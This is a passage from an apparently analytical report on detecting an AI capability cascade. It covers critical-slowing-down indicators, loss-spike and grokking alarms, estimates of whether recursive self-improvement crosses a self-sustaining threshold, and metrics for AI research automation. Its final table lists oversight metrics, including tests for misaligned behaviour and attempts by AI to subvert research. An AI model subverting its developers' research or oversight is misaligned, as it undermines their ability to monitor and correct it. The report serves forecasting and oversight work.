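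The remedy is to run the old models on the new tasks, but METR could do this for only 14 of its 33 models. Some of the rest were no longer publicly available, and others would have needed major changes to their tools. Developers could make later tests more reliable by keeping a few old models available to evaluators.

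## Applying tipping-point indicators from ecology and climate science

A test for a trend break can detect a change of pace only after it has begun. Ecologists and climate scientists have looked for earlier warnings in the small fluctuations of a lake, a population or an ocean current. Their main indicator is critical slowing down, in which a system takes longer to recover from small disturbances as it nears certain kinds of tipping point. For example, a lake that once cleared within a week of a storm might take a month in the years before it turns permanently murky.

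### Why slow recovery leaves a trace

Suppose a system has a resting state, random shocks keep pushing it away, and it returns at rate k:

dx/dt = −kx + random shocks

Here x is the distance from rest. Without further shocks, a fraction e^(−k) of any disturbance remains after one unit of time. The lag-one autocorrelation, the correlation between each measurement and the next, is also e^(−k). The variance, or average squared distance from rest, is σ²/(2k), where σ is the strength of the shocks.

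| Recovery rate k | Time to lose half of a disturbance | Lag-one autocorrelation | Variance when σ is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.37 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.61 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 3.5 | 0.82 | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 0.90 | 5 |

When the recovery rate k falls from 1 to 0.1, autocorrelation rises from 0.37 to 0.90 and variance increases tenfold. An analyst can therefore look for slow recovery in ordinary measurements, without disturbing the system on purpose. Checking both indicators helps because stronger shocks also raise variance but leave autocorrelation unchanged.

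A simple example of a tipping point is dx/dt = r − x², where r stands for outside conditions. The system rests at √r and recovers from small disturbances at rate k = 2√r. As r falls to zero, recovery slows down, and then the resting state disappears. But k halves only after r has fallen by 75%, and falls to a tenth only after r has fallen by 99%. If conditions worsen steadily, most of the slowing comes near the tipping point, which limits the warning time.

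### The usual procedure

The analyst first removes the trend, because a steadily rising series has high autocorrelation even if the fluctuations around the trend are independent. The analyst then slides a window along the record, calculates the variance and autocorrelation at each position, and tests whether they rise. Within each window, the average and the size of the fluctuations should be roughly constant. *Prospects for acoustically monitoring ecosystem tipping points* (2025) advises trying several window lengths and warns that both indicators can rise for reasons unrelated to critical slowing down.

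Neighbouring windows share most of their data, so an ordinary significance test will find far too many rises. As with trend breaks, the remedy is to repeat the whole procedure on simulated records with no real change, meaning that k is constant.

The method also needs a lot of data. The standard error of an autocorrelation ρ estimated from n measurements is roughly √((1 − ρ²)/n). If k falls from 1 to 0.5, autocorrelation rises by 0.24. The analyst needs about 105 evenly spaced measurements in each of two separate windows for that difference to equal two standard errors.

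### Success in experiments, trouble in the field

*Early-Warning Signals for Critical Transitions*, a review by Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009), brought the idea to a wide audience and proposed the same indicators for ecosystems, the climate and financial markets. Several experiments then supported it. Dai, Vorselen and colleagues (2012) diluted yeast populations more and more heavily and saw slower recovery and larger fluctuations before the populations collapsed. Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011) gradually added predatory fish to a lake and found warning signals more than a year before its food web had finished changing. Both teams controlled the cause of the change, and the lake study used an untouched lake nearby for comparison.

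Field records have been much less encouraging. Burthe, Henrys and colleagues (2016) examined 126 long-term records of marine and freshwater species. Among cases with rising variance, a turning point or both, the two occurred together in only 9%. Another 53% had rising variance but no turning point, so rising variance was a correct warning only about one time in seven. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) found that most indicators did no better than chance on plankton records from lakes. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) reports another negative result, from beehives.

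One reason for missed alarms is that systems can tip without gradually losing stability. *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems* (2026) distinguishes a gradual loss of stability from a random shock that knocks the system out of its resting state, and from conditions that change too fast for the system to follow. Critical slowing down may be weak or absent in the last two cases. Ditlevsen and Johnsen (2010) looked for it in Greenland ice core records from before the abrupt warmings of the last ice age, and did not find the joint rise in variance and autocorrelation that the theory predicts. They concluded that random shocks had caused the warmings, which would make them very hard to foresee.

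The analyst may also be measuring the wrong thing. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026), in *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*, show that stable fluctuations in other parts of a system can hide the signal until very near the tipping point. Suppose a measurement picks up a tenth of the movement in the part that is losing stability, plus unrelated fluctuations with a variance of 1. When the recovery rate k falls from 1 to 0.1, the total variance rises only from 1.005 to 1.05.

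False alarms also have several causes. Wagner and Eisenman (2015) found that autocorrelation rose in a climate model in which sea ice disappears smoothly, without a tipping point. Boettiger and Hastings (2012) identified a selection problem in which researchers who study only known collapses overestimate how well the indicators work. A stable system sometimes collapses by chance after a run of shocks in the same direction, and such a run looks like slow recovery. In simulations of a stable system, the records that ended in collapse often showed warning signals although the system had never become less stable.

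Forecasting when a system will tip is harder still. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023) used sea temperatures since 1870 to estimate when the Atlantic overturning circulation, which carries warm water north, might collapse. They estimated a collapse around the middle of this century, with a 95% confidence interval from 2025 to 2095. Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024) repeated the calculation with other plausible temperature data and got dates from 2050 to 8065. A method whose estimates can shift by thousands of years with the choice of data cannot reliably date a collapse, though this does not show that the circulation is safe.

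Bury, Sujith and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network on simulated transitions to learn subtler signs than variance and autocorrelation. The network outperformed both indicators on several test systems and could often identify the type of transition ahead. But O'Brien and colleagues found that another machine-learning classifier did poorly on the lakes they studied, possibly because real lakes differ too much from the simulations.

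### Cascades between coupled systems

Climate scientists also study whether one tipping event can trigger another, which is closer to a capability cascade. Wunderling, Donges and colleagues (2021) modelled four connected systems: the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets, the Atlantic circulation and the Amazon rainforest. Each follows an equation of this form, apart from a constant that sets its speed:

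dx/dt = x − x³ + c + (d/2)(y + 1)

The state x is near −1 before the system tips and near +1 afterwards. The pressure from warming is c, the state of a neighbouring system is y, and the strength of the connection between them is d. A system on its own tips when c exceeds about 0.385. A neighbour that tips adds a push of about d, so if c is 0.3, any connection stronger than about 0.085 will tip the system too. If c is only 0.1, the connection has to be stronger than about 0.285.

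The system that tips second may give little warning of its own. With c at 0.3 and d at 0.1, its recovery rate falls only from about 0.86 to 0.73 as the first system approaches and reaches its tipping point. The first system then tips and causes the second to tip.

Wunderling and colleagues ran the model many times with different thresholds and connection strengths. On balance, the connections made the four systems less stable. The ice sheets often started the cascades, and the Atlantic circulation often passed them on. At least one connection is stabilising, however, because a weaker circulation would cool Greenland and help preserve its ice.

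The main weakness is the inputs, since one short equation represents an entire ice sheet and estimates of the connections rest partly on expert judgement. The model was meant to explore risks, not to predict when they would occur. Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025) object more broadly that the label "tipping point" oversimplifies systems that behave in very different ways.

The same idea is useful for a map of capabilities, where an arrow corresponds to d. The effect of a gain also depends on how close the next capability is to its threshold, so analysts would have to estimate both d and that distance. The next capability might show no unusual fluctuations before the earlier one arrives.

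### Why the record of AI progress does not qualify

Frontier AI progress has no resting state, so it is unclear what "recovery" would mean. If a developer releases a model well above the trend, nothing pulls the next model back to the old trend, and other developers may copy whatever made that model better.

There is also too little data. Detecting a halving of k takes about 210 measurements, but METR's record of time horizons had only 33 models in January 2026. Models also come out at irregular intervals, while the autocorrelation formula assumes even spacing. Adding every minor release would make the record longer but would mostly add information about release schedules.

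The moving trend can also raise autocorrelation. If progress bends upwards and the analyst subtracts a single straight line, the residuals are positive at both ends and negative in the middle, so neighbouring residuals are similar. The high autocorrelation would then reflect the bend, which the tests in the previous section detect more directly.

Variance can rise because of the tests themselves. METR's estimates become much less certain when models can complete tasks nearly as long as its longest ones, as happened with Claude Opus 4.5. Larger scatter among recent models could mean that METR was running out of hard tasks. A classifier trained on simulations would not avoid these problems, because nobody has a simulator of AI progress realistic enough to train it on.

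A more plausible use of these indicators is to study the loop in which AI helps develop its successor. A burst of progress in that loop could grow or die away, depending on whether each improvement leads to more or less than one further improvement. Estimating that number requires records of the research itself, because a few dozen release dates aren't enough.

### Looking for slowing down inside a training run

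A single training run looks more promising. It can produce thousands of evenly spaced measurements, and the random choice of training examples supplies the shocks. Developers can also repeat small runs with different random seeds. However, the run still isn't at rest. Karlov and Kravatskiy (2026) also point out in *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation* that training may pass through a given region only once.

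Training also moves in discrete steps, so the analyst should look for autocorrelation near −1 as well as near 1. Suppose each step multiplies the network's displacement from rest by a and adds noise with variance σ². The autocorrelation is then a, and the variance is σ²/(1 − a²), as *Phase Transitions in Affective Meaning Divergence* (2026) derives for systems of this kind. The network loses stability when a reaches 1 or −1. Near 1, it recovers slowly, while near −1, each step overshoots and lands almost as far away on the other side. Variance rises near either limit, reaching 5.3σ² when a is 0.9 or −0.9.

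Overshooting may cause loss spikes, which are brief jumps in the training loss. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) compares overshooting to a ball that bounces between the walls of a steep valley, higher each time, until it flies out. An analyst waiting for autocorrelation to rise would miss this, although the growing variance might reveal it. However, the paper leaves open whether spikes in large runs have this cause, and there may be no warning if random shocks knock the network out of a valley instead.

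Karlov and Kravatskiy tested warnings of loss spikes in a small network learning to add numbers that wrap around. One of their measures, roughness, is closely related to lag-one autocorrelation. It divides the typical change in the logarithm of the loss from one measurement to the next by the typical spread of the whole series. If the series has no trend, roughness R and autocorrelation ρ are linked by:

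R² = 2(1 − ρ)

The roughness rule gave advance warning of all 23 spikes. A more elaborate measure, which estimates how many independent quantities are needed to describe the recent movement of the loss, warned of 22. Both produced 2.44 false alarms per 10,000 updates, or about 24 in a run of 100,000. That may be tolerable if the response to an alarm is to save a copy of the model, but not if it is to stop training.

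The evidence is less favourable at large scale. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open language models, reports that the gradient norm gave little warning of a loss spike during the training of a model with 375 billion parameters. The gradient norm measures how strongly the training data is pulling on the model's parameters. The small-network result used a different indicator, so the two results don't contradict each other, but the earlier success may not carry over to large models.

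A loss spike is also not the same as a new capability, though the two sometimes coincide. Karlov and Kravatskiy cite a 2022 study by Thilak and colleagues in which spikes came with rapid internal changes and often with better results on unseen examples. But according to Barez and colleagues, most changes in individual skills are too small to show up in the overall loss. This is the masking problem again, since the loss averages over many skills. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* likewise found a transition in a 3.6-million-parameter model that the loss curve did not reveal.

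### Warnings before delayed generalisation

Most attempts to predict an actual gain in ability have used grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only later generalises. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (Wang, Ying and Kanamori, 2026) describes a method that tracks a network's confidence in the right answers to 100 fixed questions. In each stretch of training, the method fits a simple linear rule to the changes in confidence and measures the rule's error. It raises an alarm when the error rises far enough above its usual level.

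| Alarm rule | Alarm before grokking | Alarm in runs that did not grok | Median lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error above 5 times its usual level | 5 of 5 runs | 11 of 12 runs | 1,774 steps |
| Above 10 times, in two windows in a row | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 steps |
| Above 20 times | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | – |

With the middle rule, six of the ten alarms were false. On another set of runs, the same rule detected no grokking, so the alarm threshold did not carry over even between random seeds.

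Wang and colleagues also disturbed the network by adding noise. In one group of runs, the noise moved the network about three times as far off course when the error was high as when it was low. This test is closer to the original idea of critical slowing down than most work on grokking, but they measured how far the network moved, not how long it took to recover.

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, tracked how evenly a network's internal activity was spread over different directions. In all ten runs, the activity became concentrated before grokking, by an average of 1,020 steps. Preventing the concentration delayed grokking, which suggests that it contributes to grokking and doesn't just precede it. But the concentration also occurred in a different type of network that never grokked, so it can't serve as an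 alarm by itself. Their formula for the time remaining before grokking had a 95% interval of plus or minus 6,000 steps, with an average lead of 12,370 steps.

Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, trained a network on two batches of examples in both orders and measured how much the order mattered. This measure jumped before grokking in 11 of the 12 runs that grokked on a test of following commands, and in all 15 on a test of matching brackets. In slow runs, the jump came with 90 to 97% of the training time before grokking still to go. A signal that early gives little indication of when grokking will happen. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) found that several signals of this kind, even in combination, could not predict which arithmetic tasks a network would grok.

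Random noise may be a deeper reason for the mixed results. Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, trapped simple networks in a poor solution. One stayed there for about 5,500 passes through the data and then abruptly escaped, while a network with random starting values needed only about ten passes. The waiting time depended on the strength of the noise, as physicists expect when noise drives a system over a barrier.

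If ordinary grokking works like this, Ditlevsen and Johnsen's objection applies to it. The network's resting state need not become less stable before the jump, and a network that has long been stuck may be no closer to escaping than one that has just become stuck. An analyst could estimate the average wait but not predict when a given network will jump. Other networks build up a mechanism gradually before they grok, and Ersoy and Wiesner suggest that "grokking" may refer to several different phenomena.

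Researchers have also looked for these signatures in the training of language models. *Emergent Slow Thinking in LLMs as Inverse Tree Freezing* (2025) reports that the variance of a model's accuracy on a problem peaks as the accuracy jumps. This is partly arithmetic, because an attempt that succeeds with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is highest when p is 50%. Any rise from 0 to 100%, however gradual, will produce such a peak, and the peak comes halfway through the rise instead of before it.

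### Testing an alarm on runs that cannot succeed

The selection problem that Boettiger and Hastings found in ecology also affects this work, because many studies start from runs that grokked. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, dealt with it by building runs in which induction, the ability to continue a repeated pattern, could not appear. Induction has a known precursor, a simpler component that attends to the previous token. Across 30 small networks that differed only in their random seeds, an alarm based on this precursor came a median of 975 steps before induction, about 15% of the training time. The best rule based on loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning.

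The precursor alarm did not go off in any of the ten runs on text without repeated patterns. Howe then designed an artificial language in which the precursor was useful for another purpose, and the alarm went off in all ten runs where induction was impossible. Requiring both the precursor and early signs of the behaviour at the same time removed these false alarms and still gave a median warning of 1,900 steps.

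A more general indicator performed worse. It used only the network's internal activity, and not the right answers, and at first seemed to warn of grokking 34,200 steps in advance. In a confirmation test it raised false alarms, and it was responding largely to changes Howe had made to the training. The successful forecast relied on knowing how induction develops, but critical slowing down is appealing because it should work without such knowledge.

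Howe's result covers one ability in small networks, and few capabilities have a known precursor. The developer of a leading model usually has only one full-size run, with no comparison run in which the ability is blocked. At a smaller scale, though, developers could train otherwise identical models with and without the examples an ability depends on, then count how often a proposed alarm goes off in the models that can't learn the ability.

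## Estimating whether AI research is feeding on itself

The feedback loop in which AI helps develop its successors involves a whole company, whereas a training run takes place inside one network. Economists study this loop by estimating how strongly each stage affects the next.

### How strong the loop has to be

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) divides the feedback loop into three stages. Better algorithms let a company train a more capable model with the same compute. A more capable model gets more research done, and more research improves the algorithms faster.

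The strength of each stage is its elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the other inputs stay the same. The strength of the whole loop is the product of these elasticities. Suppose a 1% improvement in algorithms raises capability by 2%, each 1% increase in capability raises research by 0.5%, and each 1% increase in research raises the rate of improvement by 0.6%. The original 1% improvement then raises the rate of improvement by 2 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.6%.

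Existing algorithms also affect the search for new ones directly. Past discoveries provide useful tools, but they also use up the easiest improvements. Adding this direct effect gives the condition for self-sustaining acceleration:

a + b × c × d > 1

Here a is the direct effect of existing algorithms on the rate of improvement, b is the effect of research on that rate, c is the effect of capability on research, and d is the effect of algorithms on capability. The total must exceed one for progress to speed up, because progress is measured as percentage growth. If algorithms are 1% better and each year's improvement is also 1% larger, the percentage growth stays the same. It rises only if the yearly improvement grows by more than 1%.

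As long as a is below 1, the condition can also take this form:

(b / (1 − a)) × c × d > 1

The first factor, the return to research, equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort when progress is steady. An analyst can therefore estimate it from past records without knowing a or b.

### Fifteen per cent against nine

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency, staff and computing power have all roughly tripled each year. When algorithmic efficiency triples, reaching a given level of performance takes a third as much compute.

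To estimate the effect of algorithms on capability, they compared models' ECI scores with their training compute. Models trained with three times the compute score about 7 points higher, which is 6.5 points each time compute is multiplied by e (about 2.72). They assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, which makes d about 6.5. Capability is defined as e raised to the power of the ECI, so c is the proportional increase in research effort from one more ECI point.

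The condition is then 1 × c × 6.5 > 1, so c must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. One extra ECI point would have to raise research productivity by more than about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research more than about 15% more productive.

The estimate of the actual effect is much rougher. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8 are 16 ECI points apart. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start of that range, and used a survey in which Anthropic staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is roughly 9% per point, compounded, which gives the whole loop a strength of about 0.56. For the strength to reach 1, the productivity gain over the same 16 points would have to be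 nearly twelvefold.

The 9% figure is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and faster staff don't speed up research in proportion if experiments also need compute. If labour accounts for half of research effort, making staff four times as productive only doubles the total, or about 4% per point. The survey also covered Claude Mythos Preview instead of Opus 4.8, so the productivity gain and the index gain don't match exactly.

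But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. Suppose productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four. The average would still be 9% per point, but the last four points would average 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to be increasing, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

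The threshold is uncertain too. One estimate they cite puts algorithmic progress at tenfold a year when it includes improvements made after pre-training. If only that figure changes, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%, so 9% would be enough. An estimate of 2.5-fold raises the threshold to 18%. Research effort may also be growing faster than they assumed, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for AI coding grew 100-fold in six months. Comparing 9% with 15% therefore shows which numbers matter, but it can't rule out that the loop is already strong enough.

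The calculation also holds computing power fixed. In practice, better models bring in revenue, which pays for more chips and data. This second loop is slower but could help sustain an acceleration that better algorithms alone could not.

### A reproduction number for research gains

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, approaches the same question as an epidemiologist might. A disease spreads if each patient infects more than one other person on average, and a research gain multiplies if it leads to more than one further gain of the same size. Burtsev's reproduction number is:

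R = g / σ

The realised feedback, g, is how much a small gain in capability raises later research productivity. It includes only the benefit that reaches the next model. If an AI system proposes ten useful changes and staff have time to check only six, the other four add nothing to g. The hardening rate, σ, is how quickly research productivity falls as the easier improvements run out.

The two conditions are closely related. If an analyst measures progress by the logarithm of algorithmic efficiency, σ equals 1 − a and g equals b × c × d, so R equals the product in the second form of Cunningham and colleagues' condition. Their calibration gives a reproduction number of about 0.56.

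Burtsev also includes the delay, τ, before a gain improves later research. If v is the current speed of progress, a small disturbance near the threshold grows at approximately this rate:

growth rate ≈ vσ(R − 1) / (1 + vσRτ)

Suppose vσ is 1 per year. Without feedback, research productivity would then fall to 37% of its starting level after a year at the current speed. If R is 1.2 and the delay is half a year, the growth rate is 0.2 / 1.6, or 12.5% a year. The effect of an unexpected gain would take about five and a half years to double. Someone looking at a chart of the system's progress could easily miss that it is self-amplifying.

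| Speed × hardening (vσ), per year | Reproduction number | Delay | Growth of a disturbance, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 6 months | 12.5% |
| 1 | 1.2 | 3 months | 15% |
| 3 | 1.2 | 6 months | 21% |
| 3 | 0.9 | 6 months | −13% |

Assuming the same hardening rate, progress in the last row is three times as fast as in the first, but disturbances die away. More staff and compute increase v, which strengthens the feedback and the hardening equally, so they can speed up progress without moving R across the threshold. Just below the threshold, disturbances fade slowly, which is the critical slowing down that ecologists look for.

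A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress a lot. With a reproduction number of 0.56, each gain leads to 0.56 of a further gain, then 0.31, then 0.18, and the total, including the original gain, approaches 2.3. If other research inputs grow steadily and training compute stays fixed, algorithms would eventually improve at a constant rate, 2.3 times as fast as without the loop. METR's finding that AI caused much of the recent acceleration at Anthropic is therefore compatible with a loop above or below the threshold.

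The delay also limits how fast a self-amplifying loop can grow. The growth rate cannot exceed ln(R)/τ, however large v becomes. This limit is about 36% a year when R is 1.2 and the delay is six months. To grow faster, a company would have to shorten the delay or raise R.

Self-amplification can also end. In one of Burtsev's simulations, R rises slightly above one and falls back below it well before AI reaches the level that the simulation treats as general human competence. AI still reaches that level after 13 years instead of 24. Burtsev chose the inputs to illustrate different patterns, so these figures aren't forecasts.

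### Crossing the threshold together

Companies also learn from each other through publications, shared software and staff who change jobs. Suppose there are three similar companies, and each gain at one leads to an average of 0.7 further gains there and 0.2 at each of the other two. Each company would produce less than one further gain internally, but the total across the group would be 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.2, or 1.1, so the group would be self-amplifying. If the companies became more secretive and each 0.2 fell to 0.1, the total would be 0.9 and the group would no longer be self-amplifying.

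When the laboratories differ, Burtsev puts the effects in a matrix with one row and one column for each laboratory. The matrix's spectral radius, the factor by which the group's gains eventually multiply in each round, replaces the reproduction number R. An auditor who correctly found a reproduction number of 0.7 at one company could still miss that the industry as a whole was amplifying its own gains.

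### Whether ideas get harder to find too quickly

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (March 2025) argues that software improvements alone could keep AI progress accelerating. If AI could do all the work of AI research, doubling software efficiency would let the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. Progress would then accelerate if doubling the research effort more than doubled efficiency again. Eth and Davidson concluded that it probably would, because software had probably been improving faster than the number of researchers had been growing.

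*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reviews newer estimates of this return, which it calls r. The central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three areas of AI research, though two of the three 90% intervals extend below one. The estimates come from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, which warns that the data and assumptions behind the whole debate are less reliable than most people realise.

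Chan and colleagues point out that the estimates could be too high, because they come from years when computing power was growing rapidly and some of the apparent software progress may have depended on that growth. The estimates could also be too low, because most leave out improvements made after pre-training.

The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but r alone doesn't determine how quickly. Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would become ten times as fast in about a year and a half if r stayed at its average estimated value and nothing else slowed progress. They assume that doubling research effort makes discoveries come 2.6 times as fast. Other models assume that it at most doubles the rate, because researchers duplicate each other's work. If it exactly doubles the rate, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months with the same r and starting pace. If it raises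 the rate by only 41%, the speed-up takes nearly four years.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that such models treat many mediocre researchers as a substitute for a brilliant one. He separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, how much research each unit of compute produces on those tasks. Efficiency gains alone leave progress limited by the tasks that still need people, and capability gains alone spread the same compute over more tasks.

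Both returns must therefore exceed one. Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Both exceeded one in 49% of 200,000 simulations, a figure he says is not the probability of an explosion. The return for efficiency was the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations.

The capability return of 3.45 relies on METR's time horizons. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every research task up to a certain length and none beyond it, and calculates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work. But METR found much shorter horizons on visual computer tasks, so length isn't the only thing that makes a task hard for AI. If some short research tasks stay hard, the true return will be lower.

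### Whether experiments need too much compute

Even a company with unlimited AI researchers would have to test their ideas on a limited number of processors. Economists often describe this with a formula in which K is compute and L is research labour, both relative to today:

research = (0.5 × K^ρ + 0.5 × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

If ρ is −0.2 and K stays at 1, unlimited labour raises research only to 0.5^(−5), or 32 times its current level. Davidson gives a ceiling of about 30 for this case in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*. If ρ is −1, research can at most double. With ρ at −0.2, compute would prevent an endless acceleration but still allow a very large one, so we learn little from knowing that there is a bottleneck unless we also have a value for ρ.

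In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, which measures how easily one can replace the other and equals 1/(1 − ρ). Extra labour can make up for scarce compute if the elasticity is above 1, but compute eventually limits progress if it is below 1. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to wages. The more easily a company can replace labour with compute, the more it should have increased its use of compute relative to labour in response.

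Their main version gave an estimate of 2.58, which suggests that compute is not a serious bottleneck. But larger models may need larger experiments, so they also tried a version that counts how many experiments near the size of the leading models a company can run. That version gave −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that labour cannot replace experiments at all.

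The second result depends on especially weak data. Whitfill and Wu applied an figure for OpenAI's 2024 split between research and training compute to every company and year. This assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The study leaves the question open, but it shows that the answer depends on whether experiments must grow along with the leading models.

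Eth and Davidson expect better algorithms to reduce the compute each experiment needs, so that the same processors can run more experiments. Whitfill and Wu reply that better algorithms also make the leading models more powerful. An experiment a tenth the size of the latest training run still takes a tenth of its compute. Eth and Davidson's argument therefore depends on small experiments predicting results at full size. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, reports evidence against this, finding that the improvements that help most at scale need the most compute to find and confirm. Chan and colleagues respond that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments, and that further research might improve these predictions.

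### Judgement, data and time

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Compute came up as a possible constraint in 11 interviews and data in five. Fifteen participants distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can easily produce many of both.

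Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Company researchers see unreleased models and recent progress firsthand, but participants pointed out that firms have reasons to exaggerate and that people who believe in automated AI research tend to join them. Field and colleagues did not randomly select the 182 people they invited, so the counts can't be used to estimate how common each view is in the field, though the responses do show which arguments researchers make.

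The interviews are also more than a year old, and TasteVal found that models have since become much better at choosing experiments. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a comparison of research decisions in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. Neither result shows that AI can come up with a new approach to the field.

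If AI systems have limited judgement, progress could come in short bursts instead of accelerating steadily. A system might quickly find all the shallow improvements to an algorithm, after which extra copies of it would add little until people found a new approach or a better model arrived. The same can happen if AI speeds up only part of the work. Suppose a training process has two stages of 50 hours each and AI makes one ten times as fast. The total falls to 55 hours, but no further improvement to that stage can bring the total below 50.

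A shortage of data may be a bigger problem in some fields than in others. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. Reinforcement learning makes models less dependent on such text in mathematics and programming. It could do the same in much of AI research, where feedback is quick, but biology often requires slow experiments. The loop could therefore become self-sustaining in programming and algorithm design before it does much for other fields.

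Training time is another possible limit, because a run can take three months or more. Improving the same model repeatedly after pre-training would shorten the delay, and more efficient training would let a shorter run reach the same capability. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much time these workarounds could save.

### The measurements that are missing

AI companies hold most of the records needed to estimate this feedback loop. Outsiders may see even less in future, since half of the 20 participants who gave Field and colleagues a clear view expected companies to keep models that can do research for internal use.

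| Quantity | Why it matters | How a company could measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency since 2024 | Sets the return to research | Record the compute needed to reach fixed scores, for both training and running models |
| Spending on staff, experiments and AI research agents | Shows how fast research effort is growing | Divide the research budget by input and adjust for changing prices |
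| Extra research from one more ECI point | Determines whether the loop passes the threshold | Assign older and newer models to research teams at random |
| Share of AI's improvements that reach the next model, and the delay | Sets the realised feedback and its speed | Trace each improvement from proposal to use |
| Value of extra staff compared with extra compute | Tests the compute bottleneck | Vary teams' staff and compute budgets separately |
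| Gains that spread between companies | Shows whether the industry could cross the threshold together | Track when rivals adopt a technique and how much it helps them |

In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing how fast efficiency grows would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all the other inputs would remove 24%. The most relevant kind is efficiency in running models, since that determines how many AI researchers a company can run, but most existing estimates of r use training efficiency.

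Randomly varying research budgets would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper alternative of asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers would still be opinions, but they would bear directly on whether researchers or compute are the bottleneck.

A trial comparing older and newer models should use models several ECI points apart. With models one point apart, it would have to distinguish a 9% gain in research from a 15% gain, and ordinary differences between teams could easily hide the gap. With models five points apart, the same rates would compound to gains of 54% and 101%. The trial should count improvements that reach the next model rather than lines of code or hours saved, which may never feed back into research.

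## Choosing indicators and alarm levels

A trial that gives research teams different models can take months, so a company can't repeat it for every new model. To watch for a cascade continuously, the company needs figures it can collect routinely, and it has to decide beforehand at what levels it will act.

### What companies could track

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics, which fall into five groups.

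| What the metrics observe | Metrics | Who holds the data | When they would move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test performance | Scores on AI research tasks; comparisons of people, AI and mixed teams; compute needed to reach a fixed score | Companies and outside evaluators | Scores move early, compute efficiency later |
| Staff time | Surveys of time saved; software that records how researchers spend the day | Companies | As staff come to rely on AI |
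| Spending | Number of researchers; division of compute between uses; compute's share of research spending | Companies, with rough public estimates | After budgets and hiring change |
| AI's share of the work | Use of AI in major decisions; lists of what AI may do without approval | Companies | As companies hand over responsibility |
| Oversight | Tests of monitoring; tests for misaligned behaviour; defects in AI's work; attempts by AI to subvert research | Mostly companies | Tests can move early, incident counts late |

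Test scores should be the first indicator to change, because a model has to be capable of research tasks before a company can delegate them to it. But a rising score shows that automation is getting closer, not how far away it is. Most current tests also cover software engineering. Comparing AI alone with experts who use AI is useful too, because if the experts do better, they are still contributing something.

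Compute efficiency can mislead in two ways. The compute needed to score 50% on a test may fall every year while the best achievable score stays at 75%. Some algorithms also improve efficiency more at larger scale. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison in which transformers, the design behind most language models, were 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. A company that only bought more compute could therefore seem to have found a better algorithm.

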